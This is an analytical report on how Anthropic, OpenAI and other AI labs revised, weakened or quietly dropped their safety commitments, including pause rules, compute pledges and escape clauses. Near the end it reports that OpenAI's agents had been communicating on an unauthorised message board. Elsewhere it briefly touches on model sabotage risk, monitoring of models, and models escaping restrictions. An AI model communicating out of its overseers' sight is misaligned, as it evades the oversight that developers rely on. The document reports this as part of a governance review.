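Version 2 also made the route to a pause less direct. One version 2 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model that was far enough below the danger thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. If a model needed those safeguards and Anthropic could not provide them immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Temporary measures could replace the full safeguards if they gave the same assurance. Anthropic would also stop training models of comparable or greater capability until its security was ready. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation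 GovAI still describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

Version 2 also introduced the escape clause about rivals that lacked safeguards. The clause covered more situations than the 2023 emergency exception, but it was still based on the assumption that someone else would create the danger first.

In March 2025, version 2.1 split the threshold for automated AI research in two. A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

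Anthropic published version 2.2 on 14 May 2025 and called it a minor revision, because it changed only a footnote about which thieves the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

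Anthropic had therefore narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it. It published the change with a marked-up copy of the policy, but Mowshowitz counts requirements that "got changed somewhat when inconvenient" among the old policy's failings. He thinks openly abandoning a commitment is much better than silently changing the policy right before a release.

By early 2026 the research thresholds were also becoming hard to apply. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. If a model crossed that threshold, the policy required Anthropic to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had promised sabotage risk reports for its most capable models whether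 or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

### Version 3.0

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it thought every developer should have to do. It moved some of the strictest safeguards to the industry-wide list. The recommendations there include security at a level that RAND, an American think tank, calls SL4, which should defeat most routine operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also recommended protection against insiders, including the chief executive, though version 2.2 had reduced insider protection nine months earlier.

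Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic presents the industry-wide list as what it would take to keep the risk low, so by Anthropic's own account a company that does less is not doing enough. He cites Peter Wildeford, who argued that voluntary self-governance will largely have failed if Anthropic does not at least match its own recommendations while it leads the field.

Anthropic did take on some new duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its deployed models, including any danger they add to that already posed by rivals' models. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Large advances in capability need approval from senior figures, including the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The ASL-3 safeguards stay in place.

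Mowshowitz calls the roadmap "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". For example, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would try, by 1 January 2027, to find jailbreaks as effectively as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people for reporting them. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding, and the goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. If it had failed, it could have explained why and set a new date, without having to hold back a model. Anthropic says it will try not to make its goals less ambitious, but it can change them at any time.

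Later versions kept this structure. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic stated that it was free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. This clarified the policy for readers who had wondered whether version 3 ruled out pausing, but it did not restore any duty to pause. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and made Anthropic's choice of reviewer subject to the Trust's approval. Version 3.3, from May, redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also gave employees a way to ask informally whether something had broken the policy.

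In early November, Anthropic was considering a further revision to version 3.4, which dates from July, to keep the development of its models under human control, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

### The reasons for the rewrite

In Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic reported mixed results from the policy's first years. The company thought the policy had strengthened its safeguards and led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. Lawmakers in California and New York had since made such frameworks compulsory. But the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous the models were, and governments had moved slowly.

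Karnofsky gave a fuller explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, speaking for himself, not the company. In 2023 he had hoped that company policies would be a trial run for regulation. If politicians later wanted strict rules, they could treat what companies were already doing as the minimum. By 2026 he thought the political will to slow AI for safety's sake had fallen well short of what he and many others had hoped. Regulators had come nowhere near requiring ambitious safeguards, or a pause when those safeguards were missing.

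One participant in the LessWrong discussion challenged this. Under the European Union's code of practice, signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which sounds much like the rule Anthropic was giving up. Karnofsky could answer that companies make that judgment themselves. But Anthropic had signed a code containing such a rule, so it is hard to argue that no government wanted one.

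His argument about rivals depends on the argument about politics, because without a law that binds every developer, a cautious one that pauses may only let a reckless one take the lead. METR had proposed its escape clause to deal with this danger. A critic on LessWrong replied that a developer that drops its restrictions to keep up with a reckless rival is no longer cautious, so it can no longer argue that the world is safer with it in front.

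Karnofsky's most concrete reason concerned security. People at Anthropic understood the old policy to mean that once models reached the highest thresholds, including AI R&D-5, the company would have to protect their weights from hackers working for governments. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should slow down that much on its own.

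Karnofsky also thought that the prospect of a pause was distorting Anthropic's judgment of its models. Staff knew that if they declared that a model had crossed a threshold, the company would have to adopt safeguards it could not provide, which gave them a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. At the same time, the evidence was becoming harder to interpret. Anthropic had turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial and much other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concluded that he had been wrong to expect a single clear line that would come early enough to prevent serious danger and late enough to persuade governments to act.

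Karnofsky makes these arguments because he wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". He fears that burdensome rules with small benefits will turn people inside the company against safety work. He thinks a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as the ASL-3 rules on jailbreaks were. Researchers prioritized a new kind of filter largely because the policy required one, and teams with quite different goals had to cooperate to deploy it. The rules for the highest thresholds, by contrast, required something nobody knew how to do in time.

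The argument about distorted judgment is good, and it would apply to any policy under which a company tests its own models and faces a heavy penalty for a bad result. Critics could fairly respond that the solution is to have someone else do the testing. Version 3 partly does this through its external reviews, but it also removes much of the penalty.

The security argument is a weaker excuse. By 2026 Karnofsky expected Anthropic's safeguards to fall so far behind its models that a pause might last for years. The commitment was meant for this situation, and the company decided that the drawbacks of keeping it were too great. That may have been the right decision, but it is hard to describe it as fixing a technical flaw.

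### Who was in charge

Dario Amodei has been Anthropic's chief executive throughout, and the company listed him in that role in its October 2026 filing for the sale of its shares. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, changed once, in October 2024, when Jared Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder. AI Productivity reported Kaplan's appointment alongside the release of version 2 of the policy, and he still held the post when version 3 replaced it.

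Karnofsky was the newcomer to Anthropic's staff, but he had begun advising the company on the policy about a year after its adoption, before he joined full-time. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and another co-founder. One critic on LessWrong was astonished at how few people had mentioned Karnofsky's financial interest in the company's success.

The board changed more than the executives did. Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, joined in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined in 2025. So some of the directors in February 2026 had no part in adopting the first version. But Dario and Daniela Amodei were directors both times, and nobody has suggested that the new members forced the change on them.

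The people who made the pause commitment also withdrew it, so a critic of Anthropic doesn't need to explain how a promise passes from one leader to the next. The case also weakens the common reassurance that such policies are safe while their authors remain in charge. Anthropic's founders kept control of the company, but the commitment lasted less than two and a half years.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic's strategy has always been to build AI carefully and, by its example and success, induce other companies to match its safety practices. He writes that he still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He is discussing the whole field, and a person can oppose a general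 pause while promising to halt his own company under certain conditions. Still, readers of the 2023 policy might have thought a pause less likely if they had known how firmly he held this view.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The best-documented evidence is a 2023 exchange that Mowshowitz reprints. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, or for how long. Hubinger replied that the critic obviously had not read the policy. He quoted the sentence about pausing, pointed out that it was in large bold type on the second page, and added that the security conditions alone could trigger a pause. He called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes". He also said there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was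 about 0 percent.

Hubinger later defended himself by saying he had only described where the lines were. Habryka rejected this because the policy had left out the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders would think a pause was a good idea when the time came. He thought an honest reply to the critic in 2023 would have been that the policy committed Anthropic to nothing and was only an internal document the company had chosen to share.

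Hubinger now accepts that people should expect less from such policies. He says he always argued that they would work mainly by becoming regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely.

Habryka also cites private assurances he remembers receiving from employees. He says some of them told him that Anthropic was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not achieve it. If he remembers correctly, they were promising what Karnofsky later called unreasonable. Habryka says none of them made the policy conditional on what other companies did, and that at most they said Anthropic would revise it as it learned what worked.

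There is no public record of these conversations, and Habryka has not named the employees. Mowshowitz believes him. The Hubinger exchange makes the account more plausible, since it shows a senior employee saying similar things in public. Habryka makes an exception for Karnofsky, who had spoken to him clearly and consistently about the policy.

Karnofsky responds that nobody should have taken a pause for granted. He says all his earlier writing on if-then commitments presented them as a route to regulation and generally discussed escape clauses. He also cites the policy's warning about developers that did not make similar commitments.

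He is right that the idea included escape clauses from the beginning, but the ones Anthropic wrote would not have covered its decision in 2026. The 2023 exception required an imminent catastrophe. The version 2 clause applied only if a rival had reached a threshold first, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Mowshowitz reads version 3 as saying that Anthropic is willing to pass a threshold first, even if its own contribution to the danger is large. By the spring of 2026 he thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead, so it could realistically pass one first. Anthropic could drop the commitment only by using its general power to revise the policy.

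The critics and Karnofsky also disagree about how much a developer can change when it has reserved the right to revise a policy. A LessWrong commenter who writes as aysja argued that readers of a "living document" expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then structure, which many of them saw as the whole point. Karnofsky replied that several of his previous projects had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed that only the details of this one would change. His reply fairly describes what he expected, but a promise depends on what Anthropic led its readers to expect. Few people would read a sentence in bold type about pausing and infer that the company might soon delete it.

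Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, conceded part of the criticism, writing that the company had misjudged what the political environment would look like by 2026, "which is sad". He said the new commitments still had some weight because outsiders could verify more of them. He also described the changes as an attempt to work out which firm commitments had the most influence. Habryka objected that a company trying out different commitments has not made a firm one.

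According to Mowshowitz, Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, granted that there is a reasonably strong case in virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with good character, for not imposing a material existential risk on the planet. This concession is only partial, because it is about whether a decent company would take such risks and leaves open whether Anthropic had promised not to. But it exposes a weakness in the argument from rivals' conduct, since someone who thinks it wrong to endanger everybody will not be much reassured that a competitor would have done so anyway.

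The philosopher Robert Long thought Hubinger and his critics were partly arguing about the word "commitment". He said anyone who had called the policy a commitment in 2023 should either have fought the change or admitted, "we decided to break our commitment".

Long's conclusion about the published policy seems right. Anthropic told readers that it might revise the text and did so openly, so it did not break a promise to pause whatever happened. But it had called the policy a commitment, put the pause in bold type and let senior employees ridicule people who doubted it. It then gave up the commitment when the drawbacks of keeping it became clear. If the private assurances were as Habryka remembers them, the employees who gave them also broke their word to him.

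### The belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier

Some critics were angrier because they thought Anthropic had already dropped an earlier commitment. Many people in AI safety once believed that Anthropic had promised not to "push the frontier", meaning that it would not speed up the race by releasing models more capable than anyone else's. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, says that employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic had committed to this, and cited it as a reason to worry less about the company. He says that when Anthropic's models reached the frontier, its defenders pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead.

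The public evidence for this earlier promise is thin. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and had held back an early version of Claude in 2022. It also argued that safety researchers needed to work with the most advanced models, and it never promised to stay behind its competitors. The claim that it did promise this rests on people's memories of conversations. Habryka, who followed up with many employees, accepts that most of the evidence is private and that outsiders will find it ambiguous. Long describes the belief as a strong impression that Anthropic gave and benefited from, although its official position did not strictly imply it.

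Mowshowitz had the same impression. He says Anthropic must have known how widespread it was and that people were making major decisions because of it, and he saw no sign that anyone at the company tried to correct it. Karnofsky conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression its scaling policy gave, and that seems to apply here too.

The belief also affected how people received the policy. Habryka says he raised the old promise with employees because he thought Anthropic was breaking it. Many denied this and told him that the scaling policy, unlike any vague remarks about the frontier, was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. If his account is accurate, Anthropic's staff used the written policy to reassure someone who already doubted the company's informal promises, which makes it harder to say that he read too much into the policy.

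Amodei now openly defends leading the field. In his November 2026 essay, he acknowledges that a leading company accelerates the whole field but argues that it can also pull other companies towards safer practices more strongly. He says Anthropic has tried for six years to manage this tension and has made many mistakes.

### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

Version 3 kept a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects what would otherwise be two years of progress in its models within one year, with automated research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speed-up. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that doubling each researcher's output would not be enough.

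Anthropic's view of this threshold changed quickly while it was preparing to sell its shares. In its August *Risk Report*, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. On 2 November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in another prospectus amendment, it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner (2026) compared the filings in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before its stock market debut, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

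The company said it based its determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are consistent, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. There is also a good reason to act on forecasts, because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it is months old. But Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much it expects them to speed up its work, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

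METR provided some independent evidence about the past when it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not.

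Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. The policy describes a state Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", in which it would record all critical work on AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by its staff and models. Anthropic also plans ambitious research on security, systematic tests of whether its models share its intentions, and internal jailbreak testing that outperforms its bug bounty program. The policy has stricter recommendations for the whole industry at this threshold, but Zinner quotes Anthropic as saying "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the November filing, the company said only that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied and would report further.

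Version 2 would probably have required much more. The threshold that Anthropic met in November closely resembles AI R&D-5, at which staff had understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky had said in February that Anthropic could not reach that level of security in time without something like a pause. The two thresholds are worded differently, and if Anthropic had kept version 2, it might have been slower to declare that it had met the threshold, which would fit Karnofsky's argument about distorted judgment. Still, Anthropic appears to have withdrawn its commitment to pause less than nine months before the commitment would have applied.

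Anthropic did slow down somewhat by postponing training its next model until January. Its shares began trading on 19 November, nine days after the determination. At the Nasdaq that morning, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). He named no threshold or test, so Anthropic will decide for itself when it is confident enough.

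## What happened to commitments after their authors left

Anthropic's founders were still running the company when they withdrew the pause commitment. At OpenAI, many of the people who wrote the safety commitments or had to carry them out have left, although Sam Altman is still chief executive.

A company can withdraw a commitment openly, leave it in place but break it, or stop mentioning it. OpenAI has done all three. Anthropic withdrew its commitment openly, which gave critics a date, a new text and reasons to argue with. When a company breaks a commitment it has not withdrawn, outsiders usually learn of it from employees, if at all. If the company stops mentioning the commitment, nobody outside knows whether it still applies.

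### The 20 percent computing pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team and wrote the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

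OpenAI worded its pledge of computing power ("compute") in two ways in its July 2023 announcement. It first said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, and added that it expected many teams to contribute. In both versions, the 20 percent is a share of what OpenAI had secured by then, so the amount would not grow with the company. But the second version may allow OpenAI to count other teams' work, and neither includes a schedule.

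In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, with Sutskever, a director, voting in favour. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever and several other directors who had supported the firing left the board. Sutskever never went back to work, and OpenAI announced his departure in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

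In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that six people familiar with the team's work all said it never received anything close to that amount. The team drew on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

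One source also said that nobody ever told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023 and so had to provide 20 over four years. On an even schedule, it would provide 5 units a year, or about 4 by May 2024. But if it provided 1 unit a year for three years and 17 in the fourth, less than 1 unit would have been due by May 2024. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it has not yet broken the pledge.

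That argument is weak because a company that planned to deliver most of the computing in the fourth year had every reason to tell the researchers whose requests it was refusing, and it would probably not have disbanded their team in the first year. OpenAI could instead rely on the broader wording and count alignment research elsewhere in the company, but nobody could check that claim unless it published figures. On the evidence Kahn collected, OpenAI neither fulfilled the pledge nor formally withdrew it.

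Kahn's sources were anonymous and probably sympathetic to the team, which limits the evidence. Leike was more measured in public, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was "sometimes" short of computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already replied to Leike online. They thanked him and described an approach to safety that emphasized testing the models OpenAI was building over theoretical work on future ones. This approach could have been a reason for dropping the pledge, but in the passages Kahn quotes they don't mention the 20 percent or deny the shortage.

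It is also unclear how much the departures mattered. Five of the sources said the team's access to chips got worse after the fight over Altman's firing, when the team lost Sutskever, its only member with enough influence to win arguments about its budget. Another said the problems had existed from the start. If so, OpenAI was already failing to keep the pledge while Sutskever and Leike both worked there, and Leike's complaints suggest that the failure helped drive him out. In either case, Sutskever and Leike could not carry out the pledge they had announced, because other executives controlled the chips.

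The announcement was also a recruitment notice, but a researcher who joined the team because of it would probably lose a promissory estoppel claim, because the pledge had no schedule or method of measurement.

OpenAI's exit agreements made such failures harder to discover. At the time, they barred departing employees from criticising the company or acknowledging the ban. Those who did either could lose equity they had already earned, so the people best placed to report a broken commitment risked a great deal of money by doing so. Altman said that he had not known about the equity provision and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was correcting its paperwork.

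### The promise to assist a rival

In its Charter, published in 2018, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

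The Charter has no revision clause, and OpenAI wrote that the document would guide the organisation throughout the development of AGI. It lists no authors and credits only feedback from many people inside and outside OpenAI, so it is impossible to say how many of the people who wrote it still work there. Several senior figures from that period have left, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Altman was already a director in 2018 and became chief executive in 2019.

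OpenAI could easily avoid having to act on the promise, which applies only if OpenAI concludes that a rival is ahead, is likely to succeed within about two years, and can be trusted with the result. If OpenAI believes it is in the lead, the promise doesn't apply. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but the two companies are fierce competitors. The Charter also gives OpenAI a reason to keep going, because its next principle is that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence. Even if OpenAI were willing to stop, it would have to negotiate an agreement with the other project, and antitrust law might restrict a deal between two leading developers to stop competing.

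For years OpenAI cited the clause as evidence of its good intentions. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI listed it alongside the cap on investors' returns as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap.

The Charter survived the restructuring partly because the attorneys general wanted it to. In its memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI agreed that the new company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use" to pursue its mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats this as a renewed commitment to assist a rival. It quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the group accepts that the promise would legally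 bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

Not For Private Gain also says the company has to "adopt" the Charter. The memorandum uses the word "publish", and a duty to publish a document is much weaker than a duty to follow it. California could still argue that a company promises to use principles when it tells the state it "will use" them.

Six months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI announced a different set of principles. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) listed five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He mentioned neither the Charter nor the promise to assist a rival. In the nearest passage, he expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could describe a joint pause, but he names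 no condition that would trigger one, and it would not involve OpenAI giving up competing.

Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for anyone. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because in June the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause about stepping aside intact. That same month, however, OpenAI (2026) cited Altman's "five core principles" as the guide to its work when it introduced its public policy agenda.

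In *Our principles*, Altman also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". If OpenAI has dropped its promise to assist a rival, he failed to be transparent about that change in the same document. It is odd that he left the promise out if OpenAI still stands by it, since it was the most demanding commitment the company ever made. He could reasonably have argued for dropping it because joining forces with the leading project might concentrate power in one organisation, which his first principle is to resist, but he did not make that argument in the document.

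OpenAI has neither openly withdrawn the promise nor shown that it still intends to keep it. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked the company to say in its first annual report on its mission whether it was still committed to the clause and what it had done to prepare.

### Revisions to the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has been more open about changes to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Aleksander Madry led the Preparedness team when OpenAI published the first version in December 2023, and the company moved him to other research in July 2024. OpenAI published version 2 on 15 April 2025 and summarized the changes in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

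One change was a new escape clause. If another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It set four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
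- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's, although the summary leaves the comparison unfinished.

The clause makes some sense. If a rival releases a model that will guide a novice through making a known pathogen, anyone OpenAI's model refuses can use the rival's instead. OpenAI's filters would then prevent fewer attacks while still hindering legitimate biologists, and relaxing them might add little danger.

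But every developer can reason this way, and each needs to be only slightly more careful than the least careful one. If a rival blocks 10 percent of dangerous requests, a developer that blocks 20 percent is more protective but still answers most of them. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was a focus of criticism when the new version came out.

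OpenAI's clause is easier to use than the one METR proposed, which would require a developer to exhaust the alternatives and warn the authorities first. But OpenAI stated its conditions in advance. A later chief executive who met them could relax the safeguards and still be following the framework, but would clearly be breaking it by relaxing them quietly.

Version 2 also dropped persuasion from the risks the framework covers. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Critics who disagreed with the change could still see what OpenAI had removed and what it proposed to do instead.

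### The rule about critical models

Version 2 also contains an if-then commitment comparable to Anthropic's old pause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes "High" capabilities, which significantly increase existing dangers, from "Critical" ones, which create new kinds of danger. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and the framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

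This rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI thought its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks and paused some training and testing. On 18 August, after the Hugging Face attack, it said it would rewrite the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, and it began releasing Astra that month.

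Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had intended to update the framework before any model became Critical, but instead improvised the safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI could reply that the framework required it to specify safeguards but not in any particular document, and that *Path to Astra* described the required ones. If so, OpenAI may have followed the letter of the rule. But a developer that sets a standard after seeing the model can choose one it knows it can meet, which if-then commitments were supposed to prevent.

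OpenAI had also said it would review the framework at least once a year. By September 2026, version 2 was 17 months old and still described the company as it was before the restructuring. OpenAI may have reviewed the text and left it unchanged, but a careful reviewer would probably have corrected the description.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the document that California can most easily enforce. Its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical definition almost word for word, but Not For Private Gain points out that the framework omits the instruction to stop development. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework still applies, so the company has kept the halt rule, but only in a voluntary policy, much as Anthropic did with its strongest commitments.

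OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version by mid-November. On 18 November, two days after California sued it, OpenAI described its current practices in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Several are stricter than before. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. It said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

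These steps are evidence that a company's safety practices can also get stronger as the original authors leave. But OpenAI took them after a serious attack and under legal pressure, and it described most of them as current practice. A new leader could therefore change them without having to explain why a commitment no longer applied.

### The safety leaders who left in 2026

By then OpenAI had replaced the head of the teams that did much of this work. Johannes Heidecke had run safety systems, including the tests for dangerous capabilities, since 2024, when Lilian Weng left to co-found another AI company. He told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving. In a memo that Wired obtained, chief research officer Mark Chen placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

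In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Chen explains that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate, and that he wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader once before in the previous two years. The arrangement may bring safety staff closer to important decisions, but their head answers to someone who is also responsible for research progress and may have to choose between that and safety.

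In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, and that Chloe Bakalar, the ethics chief, and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, had recently left. But an OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

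Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, added the denial to her original article and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. She also pointed out that both accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams each look after a different kind of risk. So the disagreement is partly about whether those people still form a team. It matters more whether anyone considers the risks together, since a model that is good at hacking may also escape the restrictions that contain its other dangers. Constantin thought no single team now had an overview of all the risks, whereas OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has one.

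Even if the Financial Times was right, OpenAI probably did not break the framework by reorganising the team. Version 2 makes the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, the main reviewer. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's advice, and the board's safety committee oversees the result. Assigning these duties to a committee is sensible because its members can be replaced. But the committee depends on specialists to do the testing, and a framework cannot keep them from leaving.

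The Hugging Face attack also cannot be blamed on the departures alone, because OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board since 12 May, two months earlier, while Heidecke was still in charge. The company then adopted its stricter rules under his successors.

Altman remained chief executive throughout, apart from the few days after the board fired him, so he did not inherit the computing pledge or the Preparedness Framework. He held the job when OpenAI made the pledge, published both versions of the framework and reorganised the safety teams. The board changed substantially. Sutskever and other directors left in 2023, and the restructured company later added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who inherited both commitments. Vélez and Vince both run businesses that are OpenAI customers.

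### New chief executives at Inflection and Stability AI

Two smaller companies changed chief executives after making public safety commitments. Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, was one of the seven companies to join the White House commitments in July 2023. Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, joined that September.

Inflection and Stability both lost their chief executives in March 2024. Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and paid to license its models. Sean White took over the remaining company and turned it towards business customers. A few days later, Emad Mostaque resigned as chief executive of Stability. Two executives ran the company until Prem Akkaraju took over in June.

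Neither change released the company from its commitments, but they may not have required much afterwards. In the White House document, promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful than the best one the company had already made. A company that stops building stronger models can therefore keep those promises without doing anything, though it would still have some general duties, such as supporting research on AI's risks to society.

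Inflection's case resembles the sale of Larch's models without the company. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and gained the right to use its technology, while the commitments stayed with Inflection, which had far fewer people to carry them out. Microsoft had made the same White House commitments, which helped. If Suleyman and his staff had moved to a company that had not made them, that company would not have inherited Inflection's.

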